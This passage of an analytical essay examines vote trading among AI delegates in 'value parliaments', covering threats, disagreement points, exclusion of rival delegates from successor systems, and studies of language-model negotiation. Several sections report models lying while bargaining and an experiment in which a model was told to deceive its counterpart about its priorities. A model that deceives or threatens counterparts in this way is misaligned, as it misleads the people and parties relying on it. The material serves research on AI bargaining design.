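Suppose Jenny's parliament uses that version, with 55 utilitarian delegates and 45 common-sense ones. If both sides honestly score the compromise at 0.95, it gets 95 points and beats the utilitarians' favourite, which gets 55. If the utilitarians score the compromise at 0, it gets only 42.75 points and their favourite wins. Fixing the ends of the scale stops a delegation from claiming astronomical stakes, but not from lying about the options in between.

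Newberry and Ord suggest that we could simply assume such problems don't arise, which is reasonable for one person's imaginary parliament. Jenny has to work out for herself what utilitarianism implies about killing and donations, and an imaginary delegate can't hide anything from her. She may still be biased towards the theory she finds convenient, but she would be deceiving herself, not being misled by a delegate in a negotiation.

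When delegates answer to real people, the designer can stipulate how the delegates behave but not how those people do. Even if an AI delegate never lies, its constituents gain by exaggerating to it, because it will pass on whatever they tell it. They might also prefer a delegate that bluffs for them. If some value systems forbid lying and others judge it only by its results, a delegate that faithfully represents the first kind would be at a disadvantage.

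Hiding stakes altogether would make bluffing harder. In Jones's model, members trade with anonymous partners whose preferences they don't know, so they can't single out Heritage as someone who will give something in return for a vote on the chapel. But they also can't tell which trades would help their partners most.

### Threats and the disagreement point

If Heritage learns about the swifts, Nature can still threaten to vote against the repair unless Heritage supports the reserve. If Nature carried out the threat, it would lose 1 point and Heritage would lose 5. Heritage would lose only 1 by giving in, so it should give in if it believes the threat. It has some reason to doubt it, because once Heritage has refused, Nature gains nothing in that session by defeating a repair it wants. But a simulated delegate could make its threats believable by letting the others inspect its program and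 confirm that it always carries them out.

A threat works by changing the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if no one reaches a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this point crucial for two reasons. No delegate will accept a deal that leaves its theory worse off than the disagreement point would, and a delegate whose theory gains little from a deal is in a stronger position than one whose theory gains a lot. They consider several possible disagreement points, some of which reward threats more than others.

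One candidate gives each theory the value of its worst available option. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah must choose between four grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures or only humans count morally.

| Application | If all sentient creatures count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
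| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the rat experiments shouldn't affect his choice, because cash is better than the experiments on both views. But if his credence is evenly split, including the experiments changes which option wins. Without them, the worst outcomes on the two views are 10 and 0, so the disease programme wins with a product of (15 − 10) × (9 − 0) = 45, while cash and leaflets both score zero. With them, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, so cash wins with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease programme.

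The humans-only delegates have gained a point, and the all-species delegates have lost five, because of an application that nobody wanted. If delegates can add options to the agenda, this disagreement point rewards them for proposing options their opponents dread.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose looking for the worst outcomes only among Pareto optimal options, which excludes the rat experiments. But if the experiments were worth 11 to the humans-only theory, they would be Pareto optimal, because no other option would be as good for humans. The disagreement point would again be −50 and 0, and cash would win. So this remedy doesn't stop a delegate from exploiting an option that it slightly prefers and another delegate dreads.

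Another candidate is the random dictator point, at which each theory's favourite option has a chance of winning equal to the credence in that theory. In the original example, Abdullah would flip a coin between leaflets and cash, which is worth 15 on average to the all-species theory and 5 to the humans-only theory. Adding the rat experiments makes no difference, because they are neither theory's favourite.

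Proportional chances voting leads to the same point if the delegates make no deals and vote sincerely. But the humans-only delegates could threaten to vote for the rat experiments. Doing so would reduce their own expected value from 5 to 0 and the other side's from 15 to −15. Faced with this threat, the all-species delegates would do better to accept cash, which gives them 10. The operator could make the threat useless by calculating the disagreement point from each delegate's true favourite. But the operator would need to know those favourites, and delegates would have a reason to lie about them.

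The third kind of candidate for the default is an outcome outside the list of options, such as doing nothing. If rejecting all four applications is worth 0 on both views, the disease programme wins whether or not the rat experiments are on the list. Delegates have the least to gain from threats under this default, because they can't change it by adding proposals or by promising to vote for something terrible.

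But an outside default can greatly favour whichever theory minds it least. Suppose Theory 1 has 99% credence and Theory 2 has 1%. Each values its own favourite option at 1 and the other's at 0. Having no agreement is worth −200 to Theory 1 and 0 to Theory 2. If *x* is the chance of choosing Theory 1's favourite, the Nash rule maximises

(*x* + 200)<sup>0.99</sup> × (1 − *x*)<sup>0.01</sup>,

which is highest when *x* is 0. The theory with 1% credence gets its way completely. This happens whenever having no agreement is worth less than −99 to Theory 1, and it follows from a general condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive. Nobody has to make a threat, since Theory 1 would concede everything to avoid the default.

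In an AI's parliament, the default might be that the system does nothing. Doing nothing is harmless when the delegates are choosing a grant, but in an emergency it could be a disaster for some of them, and the rest could then demand almost anything in return for agreeing. Whoever chooses the default therefore needs to consider how bad it is for each delegate and whether anyone can manipulate it.

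### When the first to pay may not be repaid

Riker and Brams's traders exchanged the votes themselves, but legislators usually exchange only promises. Suppose the town votes first on the reserve, then on the chapel repair and finally on the rebate, each worth +5 to its sponsor and −2 to the others. If Heritage helps to pass the reserve, Nature already has what it wanted and can save 2 points by voting against the chapel repair. Heritage gives up 2 points for a chance of gaining 5, so it should support the reserve only if it thinks Nature is more than 40% likely to support the chapel repair in return.

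In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) tested such a situation on students in committees of three. Each committee voted in turn on three proposals, each of which gave one member 6 points and took 2 from each of the others. The students knew everyone's payoffs, so they had no reason to exaggerate. They couldn't talk or make binding deals, and they joined new groups in each of 12 rounds, so they couldn't build reputations. Purely selfish members who thought ahead would reject all three proposals, because nobody would return a favour on the last vote, so nobody would do one earlier.

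Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020) compared these results with those from committees in which a chair chose the order of the votes. The table shows how often members voted for proposals that would reduce their own points.

| Ballot and order of votes | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ballot, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% |
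| Secret ballot, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Open ballot, chair chose the order | 75% | 51% | 28% |
| Secret ballot, chair chose the order | 45% | 32% | 20% |

Many students did favours hoping for something in return, and the earliest proposals benefited most. With open ballots and a random order, the member whose proposal came first repaid a supporter 39% of the time if the supporter's proposal came second, and 25% of the time if it came third. Across all the open-ballot committees, the first member voted for the proposals of people who had not helped less than 5% of the time.

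These rates of returning support seem low, but with open ballots members still gained on average by supporting the first proposal. With secret ballots and a random order they didn't, because members couldn't tell whose support to return.

The chairs put their own proposal first in 61% of cases and last in 8%. The other members mostly tolerated this. When ballots were secret, chairs also repaid support more often than other members whose proposals came first. So choosing the order of votes gives a chair power even if they can't alter or combine the proposals.

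Open voting helped the students trade, but it also made them more likely to reject a better deal. In some committees, members first voted on a package of all three proposals, which would have given everyone 2 points. Any member could veto it anonymously, in which case the committee voted on the proposals one by one under majority rule. The package failed in 64% of cases with open ballots and 48% with secret ones.

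With open ballots, members whose own proposal would come first vetoed the package in 47% of cases. Their veto rate rose from about 20% in early rounds to about 70% in late ones. They earned 1.5 points more on average by vetoing the package than by accepting it. Members whose proposals came second or third had no such reason to veto it.

This weakens the case for protecting a package with a unanimity rule. If the fallback is a series of majority votes, a delegate who expects to do well in them can veto the package to trigger them. The fallback is again the disagreement point, and the students learned to exploit it without making threats.

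### How long does a promise last?

Delegates who meet regularly have more reason to keep promises. Suppose the town holds similar votes every year, and Nature and Heritage agree to support each other's projects. Each gains 3 points a year. Once its own project has passed, Nature can save 2 points by betraying Heritage, but if Heritage then refuses ever to trade with it again, Nature loses 3 points in every later year. If δ is the chance each year that the parliament will meet again, Nature should keep its promise when

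3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

or when δ is at least 40%. The threshold is the cost of supporting the other project divided by the value of one's own, here 2/5. Delegates who ask for costly favours in return for small ones are therefore more likely to see their partners defect.

The calculation assumes that Nature can't find another partner. But Thrift would gladly trade with Nature the following year, so Heritage's refusal to trade is only an effective punishment if Thrift refuses too. Epple and Riordan (1987), in *Cooperation and punishment under repeated majority voting*, found that people in long-term political relationships can sustain very stable arrangements if they have strong norms for punishing defectors, in this case by "political banishment". This punishment can sustain a wide range of arrangements, presumably including unfair ones. For example, a norm against betraying one's partners could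 keep Nature and Heritage trading at Thrift's expense for years.

If all three delegates, including Thrift, agree to pass all three projects each year, each gets 1 point. No one can gain by defecting alone, because the other two still have a majority. But Nature and Heritage can wait until their own projects have passed and then vote down Thrift's rebate together, which gives them 3 points each.

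Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden modelled this tension in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions* (2000). Legislators in the model initially have reason to include everyone, but later have reason to cut the coalition down to a bare majority. Knowing this, they choose a voting rule in advance, and almost never one that guarantees either a bare majority or a coalition of everybody. The coalitions that form are "minimally necessary", just large enough to sustain cooperation. A delegate therefore can't count on a place in the coalition merely because its members will need each other in future.

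Repeated voting can also produce cooperation without explicit trades. *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules* (Charroin and Vanberg, 2024) describes a model by Antonin Macé and Rafael Treibich in which a committee considers one project at a time. Members support any project that raises the total payoff unless it would hurt them too much, because they expect others to do the same for them later. Members need a common scale for comparing payoffs and some idea of everyone's stakes, so delegates who lie about their stakes could undermine this cooperation.

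Automatic vote transfers would prevent cheating, at least while the software that made them stayed in place. But they would also prevent the delegates in Riker and Brams's example from escaping their losses. In some of the laboratory committees that McKelvey and Ordeshook studied, members could cancel a trade if everyone involved agreed. According to Fischbacher and Schudy, outcomes that were worse for everyone eventually disappeared in those committees, because members either cancelled all their trades or formed a majority that imposed the outcome it preferred. So it may help to prevent delegates from backing out of a trade on their own, but let them cancel it if all the parties agree.

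### Voting a delegate out of the future

The most damaging deal a coalition could make is to remove its rivals for good. Suppose a value parliament controls an AI system that is about to build a more powerful successor, and the delegates must decide which value systems the successor will represent. Every value system that would keep its place has a reason to support a smaller parliament, and only those left out have a reason to oppose it. Participants in two MIRIx workshops in Boston, supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, called this problem "ensemble stability" and could not solve it.

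Suppose Nature, Heritage and Thrift have 40, 35 and 25 seats. Nature and Heritage can vote by 75 to 25 for a successor that represents only the two of them. If they keep their relative sizes, Nature's share rises from 40% to 53% and Heritage's from 35% to 47%. Thrift's share falls to zero, so it can't recover through later trades or punish the others by withholding votes. Once the others expect to exclude Thrift, they have little reason to keep promises to it about later decisions.

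But Heritage should be wary, since Nature would have a majority in the successor and could exclude Heritage from the next one. Any other pair would have the same problem, because one member would always be larger. So a delegate with foresight might defend a rival's seat to protect its own. The rival loses this protection if the coalition writes a rule into the successor that neither member can remove the other, or if delegates look only at the current agenda. A shortsighted Heritage might support the change in exchange for Nature's votes on chapels, and notice the danger too late.

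A weighted lottery can make exclusion more likely. Under proportional chances voting, a delegation with 5% of the seats could vote for a successor that represents only itself, and it would have a 5% chance of taking permanent control even if everyone else voted to keep the whole parliament. If the system built ten successors in turn and the delegation tried each time, it would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Decisions that end the parliament therefore shouldn't go to the same lottery as routine decisions.

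Fear of exclusion can also distort votes before anyone loses a seat. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) models a legislature in which the same agenda setter serves for two periods and promises later benefits to members who support the first proposal. A large majority then votes for that proposal to keep its chance of joining the later coalition, even if the proposal benefits few members or none. In a value parliament, an AI that drafts the plans for its successor could have similar power over delegates who want a place in that successor.

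One response is to entrench the seats, so that no vote or trade can remove a delegation. Dahm and Glazer's model gives this some support, since guaranteed entitlements reduce the agenda setter's power by leaving less to promise or withhold. Entrenchment would also prevent Nature and Heritage from gaining by removing Thrift, and it would make future cooperation worth more to everyone.

The rule would have to protect shares of influence rather than a number of seats. Otherwise, the coalition could leave Thrift with 25 seats and expand the parliament from 100 seats to 1,000, or move the important decisions to a committee that excludes Thrift. The successor would also have to contain the same rule, and someone outside the coalition would have to check that it did, because a parliament can't enforce its constitution on a more powerful system that no longer follows it.

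Fixed shares become outdated when a person loses confidence in a theory or a community doubles in size. The parliament could adjust shares to reflect new evidence or a new count of supporters, but forbid delegates to change them by voting or to trade them. Delegates would then have some incentive to influence the people who weigh the evidence or conduct the count, so those people would need to be independent of the delegates.

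Giving each delegation a veto over successors would protect it more strongly, but would also let it block any improvement until the others made concessions. Even the smallest delegation could then make the kind of threat that entrenchment was meant to prevent. Limiting each delegation's veto to its own removal would give it less to bargain with, though delegates would dispute whether a particular redesign reduced their influence.

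Entrenchment also protects delegates who cheat, because the others could no longer banish them permanently, though they could still refuse to trade with a cheat for several sessions. By the earlier calculation, a delegate that gains 3 points a year from trading and saves 2 by breaking a promise would lose from even a one-year boycott, if all the others joined in and the parliament was at least two-thirds likely to meet again.

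## How do people and AI systems bargain when values are at stake?

The town's delegates put a number on every gain and loss, so each would trade any vote for a large enough gain. But many people say there are things they would never give up, whatever they were offered. A delegate that represents these people faithfully may refuse to trade some of its votes at all.

### Commitments without a price

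An absolute commitment can be described as an infinitely large stake. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, scores any agreement that includes one of a party's "deal breakers" as minus infinity for that party.

Suppose the town is considering the reserve, the chapel repair and the rebate, each worth +5 to its sponsor and −2 to the others. The reserve would cover an old burial ground, and Heritage believes that nobody may ever disturb the burial ground. Heritage then values the reserve at minus infinity instead of −2, so no trade Nature offers can win its vote.

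Nature can still trade with Thrift, which would pass both the reserve and the rebate. To prevent this, Heritage will offer to vote for the rebate if Thrift votes against the reserve. Thrift also dislikes the reserve, so it prefers this deal, gaining 5 from the rebate alone rather than 3 from both. Heritage ends up with −2 and no chapel repair.

A delegate with an absolute commitment will refuse to trade away some votes and will offer almost anything for others, depending on what the commitment forbids. If Heritage's supporters believe only that they must not take part in disturbing the graves, their delegate will keep its own vote but has no reason to bargain for Thrift's.

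A weighted lottery would also lead the delegate to treat a 1% chance that the reserve passes as no better than a 99% chance, because any chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad. A designer could instead tell the delegate to minimise that chance first and use its other stakes only to break ties. But a delegate with 20 of the 100 votes on each of ten issues would then give up all 180 of its votes on the other nine for one more vote on the reserve.

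Absolute commitments don't rule out vote trading, since each delegate normally gives up the issue it cares less about. Jenny's compromise would still work if common-sense morality forbade killing absolutely, because that theory's delegate concedes only on the donation. Two delegates can't make such a deal if they have opposite absolute commitments on the same issue.

People may also be less absolute about their values than they claim. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and others studied taboo trade-offs, in which people exchange something they consider sacred for something ordinary, such as money. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, summarise the laboratory findings. People tended to react with outrage to such exchanges but could accept trading one sacred value for another. They also modified their commitments fairly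 easily, which led some researchers to call the values "pseudosacred". But most participants were North American students considering unrealistic scenarios. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, contrast such studies with random surveys of people involved in a real conflict.

### When a better offer makes things worse

Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study. Forty-six percent of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees were also "moral absolutists", who rejected any compromise on an issue however much it would benefit their people.

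Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the settlers' basic version, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no refugees, and there would be two states. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, instead of the payment, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was meant to be purely symbolic, since the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

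Among people who weren't absolutists, material benefits reduced opposition to the deals. Among absolutists, they increased both anger and support for violent opposition.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds that settlers would express intense support for violence by about three quarters. Participants didn't become more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were probably responding to the concession itself rather than to better prospects for peace.

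The participants were answering a survey, not bargaining. Someone who tells an interviewer that an offer is disgusting may still accept it later, or may want the other side to know it is too low. But the participants had a real stake in the conflict, so their answers are more informative than students' reactions to invented cases.

Similar results have appeared elsewhere, though mostly from the same researchers. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran reports that their studies of Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians found that material incentives can backfire, even over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of related research, says that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire, but acknowledges that people may also weigh costs and benefits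 when they compete for power and resources.

If the same is true of vote trades, a delegate that only adds up stakes could make a dispute worse. When Heritage refuses to give up its vote on the burial ground, Nature might offer votes on two chapels instead of one, and then on three. Each offer would be worth more points to Heritage but might make its supporters angrier. Compensating a non-trader with votes could cause the same reaction.

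A delegate could instead offer to give up one of its own side's commitments of the same kind. A parliament that votes only on practical decisions has no obvious way to do this, but it could let delegates propose apologies or statements of recognition. These would probably mean little unless the people the delegate represents endorsed them, because an apology from a computer program may not count as a concession by anyone.

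### Arguing about values takes longer

Negotiators can have trouble even when nobody considers the issues sacred. Several experiments have found that both sides do worse when they think a dispute is about values rather than practical interests. This can happen even when the values are compatible, as with Nature and Heritage, who disagree mainly about which project the town should fund.

*Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (Harinck and De Dreu, 2004) compared negotiations over interests with negotiations over values, under high and low time pressure. People reached an early impasse more often when they had plenty of time. Those who reached an impasse were then more likely to change their approach and look for agreements that served both sides. Other studies have found a similar pattern, in which people first argue for their own side and look for exchanges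 only once they see that arguing isn't working.

So an early deadlock may be a useful stage in a negotiation over values. A value parliament that moved straight to a vote whenever delegates got stuck could miss deals they were about to find. Simulated delegates could easily keep negotiating, but we don't know whether they would change their approach as people did.

### Moral theories with a budget of votes

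In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built simple software in which programs representing different moral theories compete to control one agent. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, to teach each program how to vote.

Their main method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes for a whole series of decisions. At each step, a theory can spend votes for or against any available action. The software multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory, takes the action with the highest total, and subtracts the spent votes from each theory's budget. A theory can therefore save votes on a minor decision and spend them on a major one. This has some of the advantages of a vote trade but doesn't require a partner.

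Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on grid-based versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. When there was only one decision, both theories' delegates used all their votes on it, so the theory with more credence won however many lives were at stake. When a second trolley problem followed, with an unknown number of people in danger, the delegates sometimes saved votes for it, so the first decision depended partly on the stakes.

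In another version, the agent had three choices, which the theories scored as follows:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Duty-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing and let it hit *X* people | −*X* | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose to divert the trolley, although diverting is an obvious compromise when *X* is large. The theory with more credence had more voting power, so its preferred action won. The agent sometimes chose the compromise when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories without indicating which opponent they faced.

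They also tried variance voting, which replaces tactical votes with each theory's actual scores, adjusted so that both theories' scores have the same spread. Suppose *X* is 10 and both theories have 50% credence. If we subtract each theory's average score, divide by its standard deviation and add the results, the compromise of diverting the trolley wins with 0.97, while doing nothing gets −0.43 and pushing the man gets −0.55.

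But variance voting had the same weakness as the bargaining rule in Abdullah's case, where rat experiments that nobody wanted changed the result. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories rated very low, the agent became more likely to do nothing. The new action increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the other theory's scores, so the differences between the utilitarian scores for the other actions counted for less.

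Ecoffet and Lehman also warned, but didn't investigate, that under Nash voting a theory might gain by creating situations that are terrible for its rivals, so that those rivals use up their budgets. Because each test had only two theories, the experiments couldn't show what happens to a theory left out of a deal.

### A parliament of language models on paper

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, proposed a form of debate in which each delegate consists of three AI models. One writes an answer to a moral question from the delegate's point of view, another revises the other delegates' answers, and the third scores the finished answers from 0 to 1. Every delegate works on each answer, and the answer with the highest total score, weighted by credence, wins.

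To encourage compromise, the proposal trains each model that revises answers by rewarding answers that suit its own theory and answers that suit all the theories together. The model also gets a bonus if its revised answer scores highest, but only if that answer is acceptable enough to its own theory. This condition is meant to stop a delegate from simply pleasing everyone else.

The delegates don't trade votes, because they handle one question at a time. They are supposed to believe in proportional chances voting, but the final step works more like maximising expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale.

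Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples of answers that people had scored separately for duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The chatbots then scored 20 more answers. Their total squared errors ranged from 2.98 to 3.78, so a typical score was off by about 0.22 to 0.25. Chatbots that gave a single score for all three theories, without seeing examples, had total squared errors of 4.60 to 12.23.

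That comparison favoured the parliament because one number can't match three different scores, and the examples probably helped the parliament too. More importantly, no delegates wrote, revised or bargained over anything in the test. The results showed that chatbots from 2023 could roughly imitate people's judgements of what three theories imply, which a parliament would need, but not that they could reach a good compromise.

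Some newer systems that simulate politicians also leave out trading. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), AI agents representing lawmakers rate statements drafted by a mediator over five rounds, but don't deal with one another directly. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates negotiations between Belgian parties and compares the resulting coalition agreement with the one the real parties adopted. This comparison can show whether the simulation is realistic, but not whether the agreement was good for people outside the coalition.

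### Can language models find good exchanges?

Most experiments on bargaining between language models involve two parties dividing goods or agreeing on a contract. They can show whether models find exchanges that benefit both sides, but not whether those exchanges harm non-traders, because there are only two parties and both of them trade.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a small example of logrolling by a trained model. Two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first agent values each book at 2 and the hat at nothing, the second values the hat at 6 and the books at nothing, and both value each ball at 2. If the first takes the books, the second takes the hat, and each takes a ball, both get 8 out of a possible 10.

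Zhu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which pairs of business students and pairs of identical models negotiated a job offer with several terms. They measured how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair achieved. Some models had a planning aid that tracked the other side's preferences and suggested tactics.

| Negotiators | Without planning aid | With planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
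| Business students | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the aid, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, and the other three models in the table did significantly worse. With it, none of the models Zhu and colleagues tested did significantly worse than the students.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, got less encouraging results from negotiations over a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. They ran 100 negotiations for each setup with Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1; both are Chinese models. Sometimes they told one or both sides what mattered most to the other.

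The models understood this information but used it badly. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price also depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

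Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides, before each offer, to name something they would give up and what they wanted in return, which is essentially the form of a vote trade. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they did make were no more efficient. A parliament therefore can't assume that delegates will use a format for proposing trades well.

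But the models did better when both sides knew each other's priorities, with the sum of their results rising from 1.096 to 1.148. GPT-5's results in the job negotiation also suggest that weak bargaining isn't a general limit of language models. Newer models have replaced all of these, so current systems may well find better exchanges.

### Lies and unequal delegates

The models often lied while they bargained. Zhu and colleagues used other language models to identify lies in the transcripts and checked the results against human judgements. Without the planning aid, the lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the joint gain.

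Models often lied less when they bargained over several issues rather than price alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50% when only the price was at issue and 23% when there were several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price leaves more room for claims that the other side can't check. The rates cover all kinds of lies, so they don't show how often models misstated their priorities.

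Counting false statements can also miss the kind of deception that matters most in vote trading. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes two simulated countries negotiating over a river. Country A, which the researchers had told to deceive, cared mostly about irrigation but led Country B to think it cared most about hydropower, which was B's priority. A got the better deal, presumably because it could present giving way on hydropower as a sacrifice, much as Nature did when it pretended to oppose the chapel repair. The deception scored only 0.2 on a measure based on falsehoods, but 0.72 on a measure of how far B's beliefs had moved from the truth.

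Delegates can also gain an advantage without lying. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, the company randomly assigned each person either a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which were substantial differences given the median price of $12.

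The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. This is a small study of people trading in a friendly office, but it suggests that a community with a weak delegate in a value parliament might not realise it was getting poor deals, especially since a complicated series of vote trades would be harder to judge than the price of a used bicycle.

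Giving every delegation the same model wouldn't necessarily solve this. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, both sides used the same model, but when they wanted different options for the car, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got the option it wanted in 63% to 91% of cases. The model apparently conceded more as seller than as buyer. It might also concede more when representing some value systems than others, perhaps because it associates them with kindness or humility. That would give their supporters less influence than their seats should provide.

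### Adding a third delegate

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closest of these language-model experiments to testing the danger to non-traders. Three delegates, all played by the same model, each tried to get the most points for their own group. One delegate chose the plan for a final vote. The delegates voted on packages and couldn't trade votes, but under majority rule two of them could pass a plan at the third's expense.

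In games where the groups' interests conflicted, delegates played by GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule, and every one of those plans left one group worse off than no agreement would have. Under unanimity, they passed only two of 24, both of which helped everyone. Every game had a plan that would have helped all three groups, but the delegates rarely put it to a vote.

Ali then studied unanimity more closely with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. One game had these payoffs:

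| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the second delegate requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer put to a vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another possible compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer chose a plan that would take 9 points from the second group, although the second delegate had asked for one that helped everyone and could veto anything else. The second delegate voted no, and all three groups lost the chance to gain. In 60 such games, the delegates passed a plan that helped everyone only six times. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, they passed one 31 times. Choosing one of the four plans at random would have put a suitable plan to a vote about half the time, so the proposer did little better than chance even with this help.

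The plan that harmed the second group had the highest total, 181 points, compared with 169 for the plan that group requested. If the points are on a common scale, majority rule would have produced the larger total by sacrificing that group.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five delegates negotiated packages of five issues. A package needed four votes to pass, so four delegates could outvote the fifth. But one delegate was secretly trying to prevent any agreement. If it voted no, the other four all had to agree, so the experiment shows little about how a majority treats a delegate whose vote it doesn't need.

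The delegates could usually identify the saboteur after a few games, but like the car sellers, they didn't act on what they knew about the others unless prompted. Their results improved significantly only when the researchers also told them how to use the information. With this guidance, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

Some AI delegates also accepted deals that were bad for their own side. Each delegate had a minimum score below which its side would do better with no agreement. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the delegates without first reasoning through its decisions, 99.5% of games ended in agreement, but Sarker and colleagues counted 67.8% as invalid because a delegate had accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning, the agreement rate was 95.5% and the invalid rate fell to 14.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also with reasoning, reached agreement in 94.5% of games, with an invalid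 rate of 0.5%.

The theory of vote trading assumes that both traders gain, at least at first. But a language model that agrees too readily could give away votes its constituents needed, so the trade could harm them as well as the non-traders.

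## Which rules keep the gains and limit the harm?

A good rule should do well in two of the earlier cases, one where trading hurt the delegates and one where it would have helped them. In Riker and Brams's case of six proposals, trading took each delegate from 2 points to 0. In the case of three sponsors, each proposal was worth +5 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the others, so everyone got 0 without trading and could have had 1 with it.

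The table compares five rules and lists the payoffs in the order Nature, Heritage, Thrift. The result of free trading over six proposals is from Riker and Brams, and the other figures are new calculations.

| Rule | Six proposals | Three sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| No trading | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Free trading in pairs | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, −4 |
| Trading only with non-traders' consent | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 (or 1, 1, 1 if all three can make a deal together) |
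| Votes in proportion to stakes | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Nash bargain over all packages | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last two rows assume that the delegates are honest, and the last also assumes that every proposal fails if they can't agree. These two rules do best in both cases, but the cases favor them. Each of the nine proposals does 5 points of good and 4 of harm, so a rule that passes everything can't do badly. With less favorable numbers, each rule has weaknesses that don't show up in the table.

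### Asking the non-traders first

Since trades harm people outside them, an obvious remedy is to let those people veto the trades. If each delegate has one vote per issue and the majority decides, this rule forbids every simple trade.

Suppose a parliament has 101 delegates, and two of them swap votes to reverse two decisions that each had a majority of 51 to 50. Of the other 99 delegates, 49 wanted the first reversal and 49 wanted the second. At most 98 of them got something they wanted, so at least one lost on both issues and would have refused consent. The same reasoning works for any odd number of delegates.

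A consent rule is therefore useful only if it lets larger groups make deals. The three sponsors can then agree to pass everything. With the six proposals, the rule keeps the delegates at 2 each, and no deal can give every delegate more than that.

When a deal needs everyone's agreement, each delegate has a reason to hold out for more. If the sponsors can only pass or reject whole proposals, they have nothing to bargain over, because passing all three is the only deal that helps everyone. But if they can also agree on lotteries, Thrift could refuse to sign unless its rebate is certain to pass and the other two proposals have only a two-thirds chance each. Nature and Heritage would then expect 0, no more than they would get without a deal, and Thrift would expect 7/3.

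The rule also favours whoever likes things as they are. In the first town example, Nature and Heritage each gained 4 points from trading, and Thrift lost 4. Thrift wanted nothing to pass, so under a consent rule it could have blocked the trade however much the others stood to gain.

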